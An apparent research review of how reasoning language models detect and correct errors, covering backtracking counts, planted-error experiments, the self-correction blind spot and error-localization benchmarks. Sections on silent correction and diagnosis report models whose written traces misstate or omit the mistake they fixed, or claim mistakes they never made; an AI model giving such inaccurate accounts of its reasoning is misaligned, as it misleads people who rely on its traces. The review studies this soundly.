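Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, counted backtracks in the traces of four larger reasoning models, with 20 responses per question. In every model, correct traces contained fewer of them. These are the averages per trace for problems from three mathematics contests:

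| | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 106 | 269 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95 | 352 |
| QwQ-32B | 182 | 269 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 188 | 323 |

The numbers are so high because any use of a listed keyword counts as a "backtrack", and the list includes "but", "however" and "hmm" as well as "wait". Most of these can't be changes of method, since one of the keywords appeared about every 88 tokens in Nemotron's correct traces.

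Incorrect traces are also longer, and a longer text will contain more keywords such as "but". Hassid and colleagues therefore compared traces of similar length. Correct traces still had fewer keywords in almost every comparison for three of the models. The exception was R1-0528, whose correct traces in mathematics had more keywords in six of the seven length bands.

Matching traces by length doesn't control for question difficulty. The models wrote far more on hard questions than on easy ones, and the backtrack counts pool all the questions. Hassid and colleagues did compare trace lengths within questions, using the shortest and longest of the 20 responses to each. Nemotron's shortest responses in mathematics were right 63.4 percent of the time, and its longest 28.9 percent. The other three models showed smaller gaps in the same direction, so the longest traces were less often correct even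 on the same questions. They suggest that models explore fewer paths in more depth in correct traces, and abandon more paths early in incorrect ones.

### Trouble causes both

Most of these comparisons link changes of course to failure. But an attempt that runs into trouble is more likely both to change course and to end in a wrong answer, so the two would go together even if every change of course helped.

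Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times. In 60 attempts, its first method works, so it keeps that method and gets the right answer. In the other 40, the first method fails. The model notices this every time and switches to a second method, which works in 12 of those attempts.

| | Attempts | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Shift | 40 | 12 | 30% |

Traces with a shift are 70 percentage points less accurate than traces without one, even though the model detects errors perfectly and none of its shifts did any harm. The shifts raised the number of correct attempts from 60 to 72. All the attempts are at the same problem, so a regression that holds the problem fixed would show the same gap. Such a regression removes differences in difficulty between problems, but one attempt can still go worse than another because of an unlucky first step.

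The 8-point gap in mathematics is therefore compatible with good error detection, no error detection, or harmful shifts. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro's comparison can't establish their claim that shifts are "generally harmful to accuracy", because it doesn't show what would have happened in the same trace if the model had carried on without shifting.

Their own appendix contains a sign that trouble explains much of the raw gap. At the highest temperature, the larger Qwen model's first answers in mathematics were right 35 percent of the time with a shift and 65 percent without. On the traces that also had a forced second attempt, about half of the total, the *second* answers were right 45 percent of the time if the first attempt contained a shift and 65 percent if it didn't. About two thirds of the gap was still there after another try. This is what we would expect if shifts mark out problems that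 the model finds hard. (If the model could see its first attempt, it may also have carried over some of the same mistakes.)

A model can also be right to abandon an attempt but gain nothing from it if it can't keep track of what it has already tried. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, show this with a game where the player has to make 24 from four numbers. With 12, 13, 2 and 8, one solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). In one trace, a model kept trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, and each time it correctly rejected the result, 19. In another, the model repeated a loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. On other tasks, models tried to return to an earlier decision but restored the wrong state.

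### Backtracking learned by imitation

A model may also make a mistake and correct it because its training texts contain mistakes followed by corrections. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) studied this in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, using tiny models trained from scratch. One of their tasks was CountDown, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A search program worked through 500,000 games, backing up whenever it hit a dead end, and solved 57 percent of them. One model learned from full transcripts of these searches. Another learned only from the steps that led to a solution, and made several separate attempts at each test problem.

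The first model learned to back out of dead ends, but it also learned to make the wrong turns that lead to them. On problems where the search program made many wrong turns, the model tended to make many too. The model whose training data contained no mistakes needed at most ten attempts for most of the problems it could solve. With the same amount of computation, it also solved more CountDown problems than the first model. This comparison counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which makes sense only for puzzles whose answers are easy to check. On Sudoku, however, the model that backtracked did better.

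Qin and colleagues explain that a model trained to predict the next token learns to make the mistake and then fix it, because both are part of the same sequence. If so, a high number of successful reversals partly reflects how many unnecessary mistakes the model makes. The INSOLE trace looks like a small example of this, in which the model imitates the prompt.

Training with reward can take a model beyond imitation. When Qin and colleagues trained the backtracking model further with reward, it found new search strategies and improved considerably. Even without reward training, it did about as well as the comparison model on CountDown when they left the last step of each search out of the transcripts, which suggests it could do some of the searching without writing it down. R1 learned from both written examples and reward, so it may combine imitated habits with strategies that raised its score.

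### Designs that separate trouble from its effects

The most direct way to test whether changing course helps is to stop a trace just before a change and continue it many times from that point. Experimenters let the model change course in half of the continuations and prevent it in the other half. Both halves start from the same problem and working, so any difference in accuracy comes from the change of course or from the method of preventing it. In the invented example, none of the 40 dead ends would lead to a right answer if the model had to carry on, but 12 would if it could switch.

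Long and colleagues used a similar design, interrupting rechecks with an inserted sentence, but that sentence could itself mislead the model. Blocking words like "wait" avoids this problem, although the model may then change course using different words.

An experiment like this measures whether changing course improves the answer. It doesn't establish whether the model changes course because of an error, since a model that switched at random could also gain if its first methods were bad enough. To test that, researchers need to measure, on the same problems, how often the model abandons wrong answers and methods (the hit rate) and how often it abandons correct ones (the false-alarm rate). In the invented example, the hit rate is 100 percent and the false-alarm rate is 0, which the accuracy figures don't show.

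Abandoned answers are easy to score with an answer key, and Cui and Ye could use one to score every pass through their model. Abandoned methods are much harder to score, because a method that looks hopeless halfway through might still have worked. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inserting a known error into the model's reasoning.

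## Tests with planted errors

Experimenters can plant an error by writing the first part of a model's trace with a mistake in it and letting the model write the rest. They then know where the mistake is, whereas mistakes in ordinary traces are hard to detect or even define, as Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* Planting errors also lets experimenters hold difficulty constant, as Kou and colleagues did by comparing the same working with and without a mistake.

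### Recognizing bad working and recovering from it

Yang and colleagues (a different Yang from the one who defined the Confidence Level) prepared four kinds of "unhelpful thought":

- Uninformative thoughts are filler such as "Let me check that", with nothing about the problem.
- Irrelevant thoughts solve a completely different question.
- Misdirecting thoughts solve a slightly altered question, for example finding p(6) for one polynomial when the question asks for p(8) of another.
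- Incorrect thoughts work on the right question but reach a wrong answer.

The researchers used 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and coding. They tested five R1-Distill models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters and learned to reason from R1's outputs.

In one test, each model was given a question and had to judge a thought about how to solve it. Most models recognized uninformative, irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts as unhelpful, and the large models were nearly perfect on irrelevant ones. All five models were poor at recognizing incorrect thoughts, and judged them less accurately than they solved the same questions from scratch. This is partly because they were told not to solve the question themselves. But they were also much better at accepting correct working than at rejecting incorrect working, so they may be biased towards acceptance.

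In the other test, the model's own trace began with the same thoughts. Every model averaged above 70 percent accuracy without them. Inserting them always lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92 percent of its original value, equivalent to a fall from 75 percent to 6. Irrelevant thoughts were among the most damaging, although the models easily recognized them when asked. When only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought was inserted, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Larger models in two other families also did no better than smaller ones, or did worse.

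Yang and colleagues read 30 traces in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after they inserted one of these short irrelevant thoughts. The model continued the inserted thought in 28 of them, but 29 of the 30 contained at least one "aha moment", in which the model reconsidered some detail of the wrong problem. Anyone counting such moments would have mistaken them for self-correction.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text helped most with incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 points in those cases, but still reached at most about half its normal level. A general instruction to watch for mistakes made almost no difference.

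Yang and colleagues conclude that these models are far from having a general "meta-cognitive" awareness. The results with irrelevant thoughts are striking, but an irrelevant thought may contain no false statements. A model that continues one has lost track of the question, which is different from overlooking a wrong step. The incorrect thoughts are a better test of error detection because they contain real mistakes, made by a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. But each one is a complete failed attempt, and the tested model wrote none of it.

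Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) raise this objection in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They took a model's own correct trace, made changes at five points, and had the model continue eight times from each. Most changes affected only one step. The nine open-weight models they tested recovered from nearly all the changes, including false facts and wrong steps. Early changes did more damage, and larger models generally recovered better.

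This test was also much easier, because it used only problems that all nine models had already solved. In addition, some of the planted mistakes may not have been mistakes. Another language model wrote them, and the example printed in the paper is actually a correct step. The problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. The "wrong" step sets the new number equal to both 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original, which is what the problem requires (the answer is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12).

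Von Recum and colleagues also included harmless changes, which most studies of planted errors leave out. Paraphrasing the models' reasoning made them express less doubt and lowered their accuracy. So how readily a model rechecks its work depends partly on the style of the preceding text, even when that text contains no error.

### The same mistake in a user's message

A model may leave a mistake alone because it can't recognize it, or because it doesn't look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these by placing the same mistake either in the model's own output or in the user's message. The difference between the two is the "blind spot":

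blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's output ÷ accuracy with it in the user's message)

There are three levels of test. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school mathematics problems, with mistakes that GPT-4.1 wrote into the solutions. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with real mistakes by language models. These are the average accuracies of 14 non-reasoning models:

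| | Mistake in model's output | Mistake in user's message | Model's output plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

On average, the models recovered from mistakes in their own output about 35 percent as often as from the same mistakes in a user's message, a blind spot of 64.5 percent. Appending "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent.

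Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-0528, which was trained partly with rewards, averaged 90.8 percent when the mistake was in its own output, compared with 56.7 percent for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. But adding "Wait" raised V3's average to 90.2 percent.

Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning datasets Tsui examined, the median example contains no "correction markers" such as "wait", "but" or "however". In two large datasets of reasoning traces, the medians are 30 and 170. To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. More than 98 percent of those traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than new ways to spot mathematical errors.

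That habit could be useful even if it isn't sensitive to errors. Every item in the benchmark contains a mistake, so a model that rejected everything would do well. The results don't include a false-alarm rate. On half of the SCLI5 questions, the model only has to choose the larger or smaller of two numbers, so changing the answer is enough to correct it. Adding "Wait" also hints that something is wrong, much like the "find problems" prompts in the earlier dispute.

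The comparison with user messages also can't separate the effect of who appears to have written the mistake from the effect of starting a new turn, as Tsui acknowledges. When the mistake is in the user's message, the model begins a new reply and can solve the problem from scratch, but when it is in the model's own output, the answer may already look finished, in which case the model will most likely stop.

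### Bypassing, correcting or following the mistake

In September 2026, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, sorted what happens after a planted error into three outcomes. The model can bypass the error and reach the right answer without mentioning it, correct it explicitly, or follow it to a wrong answer, which they call propagation. They changed one step in a solution that had led to the right answer, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The datasets were GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and BBH (harder reasoning tasks):

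| | Normal accuracy | Bypassed | Corrected | Propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, BBH | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBH | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
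| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, BBH | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more on harder material. In the clearest comparison, where each planted error was an altered number or operation, Gemma followed 3.9 percent of the errors on GSM8K arithmetic problems and 64.5 percent on harder, multistep arithmetic. Adding one to a number was about as harmful as more than doubling it, so the size of the error hardly mattered.

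The split between bypassing and correcting is much less reliable because it depends on a model judge. Rewording the judge's instructions changed the bypassed share of the non-propagated cases from 4 to 89 percent. Human annotators thought the published labels counted too many corrections. In a random sample, they also found fewer propagated errors on BBH, 24 percent compared with 44 percent under automatic scoring, because the scoring had marked some right answers wrong. The rate still fell across benchmarks, to 15 percent on MMLU and zero on GSM8K.

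A high bypass rate is hard to interpret. The model may have noticed the error and fixed it silently, as may happen in the recoveries from corrupted arithmetic in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). It may also never have used the altered step, and so had nothing to repair. Jia and Mu favor the second explanation for GSM8K, where they think Gemma can reach the answer by shortcuts.

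The reasoning model's low propagation rates also call for some caution, because its altered steps came from the solution it writes after its reasoning trace. If the trace was still in context, the model could probably have copied the right answer from it.

Recovery rates for the same model can differ widely between tests. Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in about 88 percent of Jia and Mu's GSM8K continuations, but in only 1.9 percent of Tsui's GSM8K-SC problems. Jia and Mu used questions that Llama had already solved, and kept Llama's own correct steps up to the error. In Tsui's test, GPT-4.1 had rewritten the solution so that it led to a wrong answer. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenters inserted and where.

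### Is a planted error the model's own?

A more basic problem with all these tests is that the model probably wouldn't have written the planted error itself. If it objects, it may be reacting to an unexpected passage rather than to a mistake.

Models treat their own text differently from other text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Chat models had three to four times lower entropy when continuing their own text than when continuing text from elsewhere. G. and Lindsey traced part of this effect to an internal signal of how unlikely the latest token was. A planted error would often trigger such a signal, but so would a correct statement in an unfamiliar style. Some models can also report that text isn't theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan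 and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of inserted passages that contradicted its usual preferences, with no false alarms.

A natural error is different because the process that produced it also does the checking. Suppose a model in the pencil problem writes 17 × 4 = 58 because its own calculation favors 58. If it repeats the calculation, it will probably get 58 again. If an experimenter writes 58 where the model would have written 68, the same recheck exposes the error. The words on the page are identical in both cases. (People have a similar difficulty when they proofread their own writing.)

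Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained small models on solutions to multiplication problems and four-by-four Sudokus. Some solutions contained a planted error, followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then tested the models on new planted errors and on natural ones, which came from sister models that had trained only on correct solutions:

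| | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In the last case, the share of errors the model corrected fell further, from 99 to 40 percent. When a model recognized an error but failed to fix it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step.

The planted errors were fairly realistic. In multiplication, the program that generated them could reproduce at least 95 percent of a sample of natural errors digit for digit. But it couldn't reproduce the connection between an error and the place where the model tends to make it. This fits the idea that a recheck often repeats the calculation that went wrong.

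The gap may be a different size in large reasoning models. The models tested had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training on planted errors gave them an obvious advantage with such errors. Reward training instead exposes a model to its own mistakes.

### Which way the estimates lean

Planting a single wrong step in otherwise familiar working probably makes models look more sensitive to errors than they are, because the step is unexpected and the model's own calculation is likely to contradict it.

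The choice of problems adds to this bias. Experimenters usually plant errors in problems that the model has solved, while natural errors cluster in problems that it finds hard. Take the earlier example of 100 easy and 100 hard questions, which a model solves 90 and 30 percent of the time. Suppose it never notices an error, but simply solves the question again:

| | Easy | Hard | Right on the next attempt |
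|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a natural error | 10 | 70 | 30 of 80 (37.5%) |
| Correct answers, each given a planted error | 90 | 30 | 90 of 120 (75%) |

The model recovers from planted errors twice as often, although it detects neither kind. Tsui found a much larger gap. Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer on 65.2 percent of the GSM8K-SC problems when the mistake was in the user's message, but only 9.9 percent of the time when the message contained one of its own natural errors from another set of mathematics problems. Those problems were generally harder, and Llama had already failed them, so this comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from a failure to notice its own errors.

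Long inserted passages can bias the estimates the other way. The models that Yang and colleagues tested had to abandon an entire line of thought that they might never have started, and its confident style may have discouraged rechecking. Inserted text can also have too little influence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that models facing an ethical decision often ignored or quickly overwrote sentences inserted from elsewhere. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point in the trace had larger effects. So neither the poor recovery in Yang and colleagues' test nor good recovery from one altered step establishes how well models catch their own errors.

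### A fairer test

An alternative to planting errors is to use the model's own failures. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Qwen3-4B continued its own failed traces on the 2026 AIME from ten evenly spaced points, 16 times from each. It also attempted each problem from scratch as a baseline. In the traces the paper shows, the model usually succeeded from early points, but past some point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses a similar method, but only on 131 problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, to exclude problems beyond the models' ability.

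Both tests cut the traces by length, so they don't measure what happens immediately after an error. They also start only from failed traces, so they leave out any error that the model caught and repaired on the way to a right answer. This makes the model look less sensitive than it is.

A better test would start from correct partial working that the model wrote itself, and have the model write the next step many times. Some of these steps will be wrong. The experimenters would then have the model continue from both the right and the wrong steps, and record how often it questions each. This would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at the same point in the same problem, using only text the model wrote. To measure repair as well, they could compare the final answers with those from fresh attempts.

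An analysis of the results should also account for how often the model makes each error. If the model writes 17 × 4 = 68 in 95 samples out of 100 and 58 in the other five, a recheck will probably catch the 58. If it writes 58 in 95 samples, a recheck will probably confirm it. Most planted errors resemble the rare errors, so they reveal little about the mistakes that a model makes consistently.

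## Whether the stated mistake is the real one

A model that changes its answer often gives a reason, such as "I forgot to carry the 1". The reason can be wrong even when the new answer is right. Suppose that in the pencil problem a model writes 17 × 4 = 58, gets 398 pencils and answers 359. Its only mistake is the 58. Here are three invented ways it could still reach 369:

- It writes "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58" and works forward from there. The flag is right, and so is the diagnosis.
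- It writes "Wait, I forgot to carry the 1 in the subtraction", starts over, and this time gets 17 × 24 = 408 and 408 − 39 = 369. The flag is right but the diagnosis is wrong, because 398 − 39 really is 359.
- A few lines later it writes "So 17 × 24 = 408, and 408 − 39 = 369", and never mentions the 58. This is a silent correction.

In a fourth case, the model reports a mistake it didn't make. It correctly gets 369, writes "Wait, I forgot to carry the 1", subtracts again and gets 369 again.

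All four traces end in 369, so a researcher who scores only final answers can't tell them apart.

### Measuring a diagnosis

To separate these cases, researchers need to know where the mistake is, if there is one, and compare it with what the model writes. Each case then has its own measure:

| Case | Measure |
|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | Of the real mistakes that the model flags, the share it identifies correctly |
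| Wrong diagnosis | The rest of the real mistakes that it flags |
| Invented mistake | Of the traces with no mistake, the share in which the model claims one |
| Silent correction | Of the traces with a mistake, the share that reach the right answer without mentioning it |

The third measure is a false-alarm rate that counts claims of a mistake, whether or not the answer changes. The others can differ a great deal between models with the same accuracy. Take two invented models, each with 100 traces that contain a mistake:

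| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with the right diagnosis | 60 | 5 |
| Fixed, with a wrong diagnosis | 5 | 20 |
| Fixed silently | 10 | 50 |
| Not fixed | 25 | 25 |

Both models reach the right answer 75 percent of the time. But when model A flags a mistake, it is the real one in 60 of 65 cases, compared with 5 of 25 for model B. A reader of model A's traces would learn what it tends to get wrong, while model B's traces would mostly mislead them.

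A model can also identify the right mistake by luck. If exactly one of a solution's ten steps is wrong and the model picks a step at random, it will be right a tenth of the time, and more often if it picks only from the steps that involve arithmetic.

Graders also have to decide what counts as the mistake. In the pencil trace, the total of 398 is also wrong, but only because the 58 is wrong. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) prompts a model to find the step where its own solution first went wrong, "not just the symptom". The prompt includes a warning that a misread problem can look fine for several steps before the error shows.

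*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a measure of this kind to models that audit another system's restaurant recommendations. It counts a "right-reason hit" only if the auditor names the requirement that the recommendation violates. The auditors caught almost every bad recommendation, and they named the right requirement in 98 percent of those cases. The task made this easy, because each bad recommendation violated one requirement from a short list, and the auditor could always see a customer review that revealed the problem.

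Yet some of the same auditors often rejected good recommendations, so a model that explains real mistakes very well can still report many that don't exist. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 58 to 96 percent as the researchers attached a more detailed account of how the recommendation had supposedly been checked.

### Finding the wrong step

Tyen and colleagues found in 2023 that models were poor at locating a mistake in a chain of reasoning, but repaired it well once they knew where it was. Their success at repair may be less impressive than it sounds. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, point out that continuing from the correct steps before a mistake takes only the abilities the model used to write those steps.

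Finding the mistake remained hard for some later reasoning models. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, by Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, includes results on BIG-Bench Mistake, Tyen and colleagues' dataset. Each item is a solution with at most one wrong step, and the model must give that step's number or report that there isn't one. Qwen3-4B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill models got 53 to 55 percent right, and the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill got 26 percent. On ProcessBench, which uses math solutions, the same four models scored 40 to 79 percent.

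Errors are harder to find in long traces because there is much more text to search. DeltaBench (He et al., 2025) uses long traces from reasoning models such as QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. Phan and colleagues cite it as evidence that language models struggle to detect errors in such traces.

All these tests give a model somebody else's working, or at least working from another session. Samanta and colleagues had eight Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, look for the first wrong step in their own solutions. The problems came from six sets covering mathematics, science and common sense. The model wrote its solution either as separate, numbered steps or as an ordinary chain of thought, from which it later had to quote the faulty passage. After a wrong answer, a program flagged the answer as wrong and prompted the model to locate the first error. The model then resumed from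 just before the point it had identified.

Individual steps had no answer key, so three stronger models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini) each picked the first wrong step, and the earliest of their choices became the reference. The tested models went back to the first error or earlier in 60 to 80 percent of cases with separate steps, and in 30 to 45 percent of cases with ordinary traces. In ordinary traces, they tended to identify a passage after the first error as the mistake.

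The 60 to 80 percent figure counts guesses that are too early as successes, so it doesn't measure how often a model correctly identifies its mistake. A model that always picked its first step as the mistake would score 100 percent. The larger models weren't doing this, since their choices clustered around the reference step. But the reference step is itself uncertain, because the three judges agreed unanimously on only 51 percent of solutions with separate steps, and within one step on 74 percent.

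Models were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer when they went back to a point before their first error as when they kept that error. This fits the idea that diagnosing an error well helps a model fix it. Difficulty could also explain part of the gap, because on hard problems it is probably harder both to locate an error and to avoid a new one. Going back further also means rewriting more of the solution, which makes the attempt more like a fresh one. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work through resampling rather than genuine self-correction.

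In a second experiment, the models had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong. With a single check per round, they flagged 68.3 percent of wrong answers and 33.1 percent of right ones, a d′ of about 0.9. Samanta and colleagues also had each model make nine checks and tried different rules for combining them:

| Rule for flagging an answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d′ | c |
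|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of nine checks rejects it | 94.6% | 69.1% | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Most of nine checks reject it | 70.2% | 30.1% | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| All nine checks reject it | 34.7% | 5.4% | 1.2 | +1.0 |

Changing the rule shifted the criterion a lot but barely changed sensitivity. (These d′ and c values are approximate because they come from pooled rates.) Under every rule, the models broke a larger share of their right answers than they fixed of their wrong ones. With the single check, for example, they broke 10.9 percent of their right answers and fixed 6.2 percent of their wrong ones. Flagging two thirds of the wrong answers led to very few repairs.

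### Mistakes that disappear without comment

Researchers knew about silent correction before they studied it in reasoning models. In 2024, Yee and colleagues reported in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* that models sometimes reached the right answer without correcting the errors in their written reasoning. Changing how obvious the error was affected these silent recoveries differently from those in which the model corrected the text, which suggested that the two had different causes. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues also described models silently correcting errors that nobody had planted, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*.

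Phan and colleagues measured this by planting arithmetic mistakes in the traces of four reasoning models. For each problem, drawn from GSM8K or MATH500, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a trace, put a mistake in the first suitable calculation, and stopped there. The tested model continued the trace and then wrote its final answer, a separate and usually shorter solution. The researchers scored the trace's conclusion and the final answer separately.

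In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted trace gives 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model continued from there, calculated that 10 eggs were left, and ended its trace with $20. Its final answer instead gave 3 + 4 = 7, which left 9 eggs and the correct earnings of $18. The output contains no acknowledgment that the two solutions disagree.

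This was the usual outcome for the R1-Distill models. On GSM8K, 55 to 78 percent of their runs had a wrong trace and a right final answer, and fewer than 6 percent corrected the mistake within the trace. On MATH500, the silent share was 41 to 59 percent. Qwen3-4B behaved very differently. It recovered within the trace in 42.7 percent of GSM8K runs and 81.9 percent of MATH500 runs, and silently in 20.1 and 10.8 percent. (The paper's appendix gives 5.8 percent for the last figure.)

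The paper calls recoveries within the trace "explicit", but the scoring checked only whether the trace ended in the right answer. If a model wrote 6 and then used 7 two lines later without mentioning the change, the recovery would count as explicit. Some of Qwen3-4B's "explicit" corrections may therefore also be silent.

### Correction or a second solution?

The obvious rival explanation is that the model doesn't notice the mistake and simply solves the problem again when it writes the final answer. Phan and colleagues consider this, along with the possibility that the model has memorized the answers to well-known problems. They changed the set-up in several ways:

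- They had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers and settings.
- They added "Wait" after the planted error.
- They ended the trace right after the error, so that the model went straight to its final answer.
- They hid the question, leaving only the faulty trace.
- They made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above".

This table shows the percentage of GSM8K runs with a wrong trace and a right final answer:

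| | R1-Distill 8B | R1-Distill 14B | R1-Distill 32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 55.1 | 77.4 | 74.0 | 20.1 |
| Rewritten problems | 68.5 | 71.2 | 71.6 | 48.7 |
| "Wait" added | 21.8 | 31.5 | 30.3 | 3.0 |
| Trace ends at the error | 67.3 | 77.6 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| Question hidden | 41.4 | 62.0 | 66.8 | 12.1 |
| "Based on my thinking above" | 31.6 | 55.3 | 62.6 | 12.2 |

The rates stayed high on the rewritten problems, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. According to Phan and colleagues, silent fixes fell after "Wait" because the models fixed more of the errors within the trace, not because they recovered less.

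Phan and colleagues rely on the last two variants to reject the idea that the model solves the problem again. But the model can still do that in both. When the question is hidden, the faulty trace in the duck example still mentions the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for baking and the $2 price, so the model can add 3 and 4 again from the trace alone. When the answer starts with "Based on my thinking above", the model can still redo the arithmetic in the next sentence. The rates did fall in both variants, by 7 to 24 percentage points, so the missing question and the added words made some difference.

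The variant with the shortened trace favors the rival explanation. Qwen3-4B reached the right answer in 80.5 percent of runs when it went straight from the error to its final answer. When it could keep reasoning, and so had more room to notice the mistake, it recovered in only about 63 percent of runs, counting both open and silent recoveries. The most likely reason is that going straight to the answer let it solve an easy problem from scratch, before it had built more work on the wrong number.

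Natural mistakes provide another test. In ordinary runs without planted errors, silent recovery occurred in at most 1.9 percent of all runs. Most of those runs contained no mistake, however, so the share of wrong traces is more useful. On GSM8K, between 5 and 11 percent of the wrong traces led to a right final answer:

| GSM8K, no planted error | Wrong traces | Wrong trace, right final answer | Share of wrong traces recovered |
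|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 17.5% | 1.9% | 11% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 7.3% | 0.5% | 7% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 5.5% | 0.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1% | 0.2% | 5% |

That is still far below the rates for planted errors. Phan and colleagues take the difference to mean that models don't use their hidden ability to criticize their work unless someone has inserted an error. A simpler explanation is that the final answer repeats the model's own calculations, which would usually replace GPT-5's mistake but reproduce one the model made itself. This predicts many silent recoveries from planted errors and few from natural ones, even if the model never notices an error.

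Some of the evidence for detection comes from the models' internal activations rather than from outcomes. Phan and colleagues also found a direction in these activations that distinguishes recovered runs from ordinary ones, and amplifying it raised recovery. But making the models more likely to recalculate would also raise recovery, so the increase doesn't establish that they detected an error.

To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how often a model redoes its calculations in the final answer when the trace is correct. If it does so as often as when the trace contains an error, the planted error didn't trigger the recalculation. If it does so mainly when the trace contains an error, the silent corrections are a response to the error, even though the model never mentions it.

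### Whether a diagnosis changes what comes next

A model that correctly identifies its mistake should be more likely to avoid it on the next attempt. *Illusions of reflection*, by Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, tested this in 2025 with eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model. Each model had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose problems have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

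Each new question had to work in the same way as existing ones without copying them. Three language models judged the new questions. When a question failed, its author had to explain why and write itself advice in the form of an explanation, keywords or step-by-step instructions. It then retried both with that advice and without any.

The average share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 percent. But of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85 percent failed in the same category as the first attempt, compared with about 75 percent for the random baseline.

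This count leaves out every attempt in which the advice worked, so it can't show how often a diagnosis helps. The 75 percent baseline also pools all eight models. A model that has one persistent weakness, such as copying, would exceed it with any advice or none. The plain retry is therefore a better comparison:

| Second attempt | Failures that repeated the first category |
|---|---|
| Plain retry | 88.8% |
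| Step-by-step instructions | 84.7% |
| Explanation | 84.4% |
| Keywords | 83.6% |

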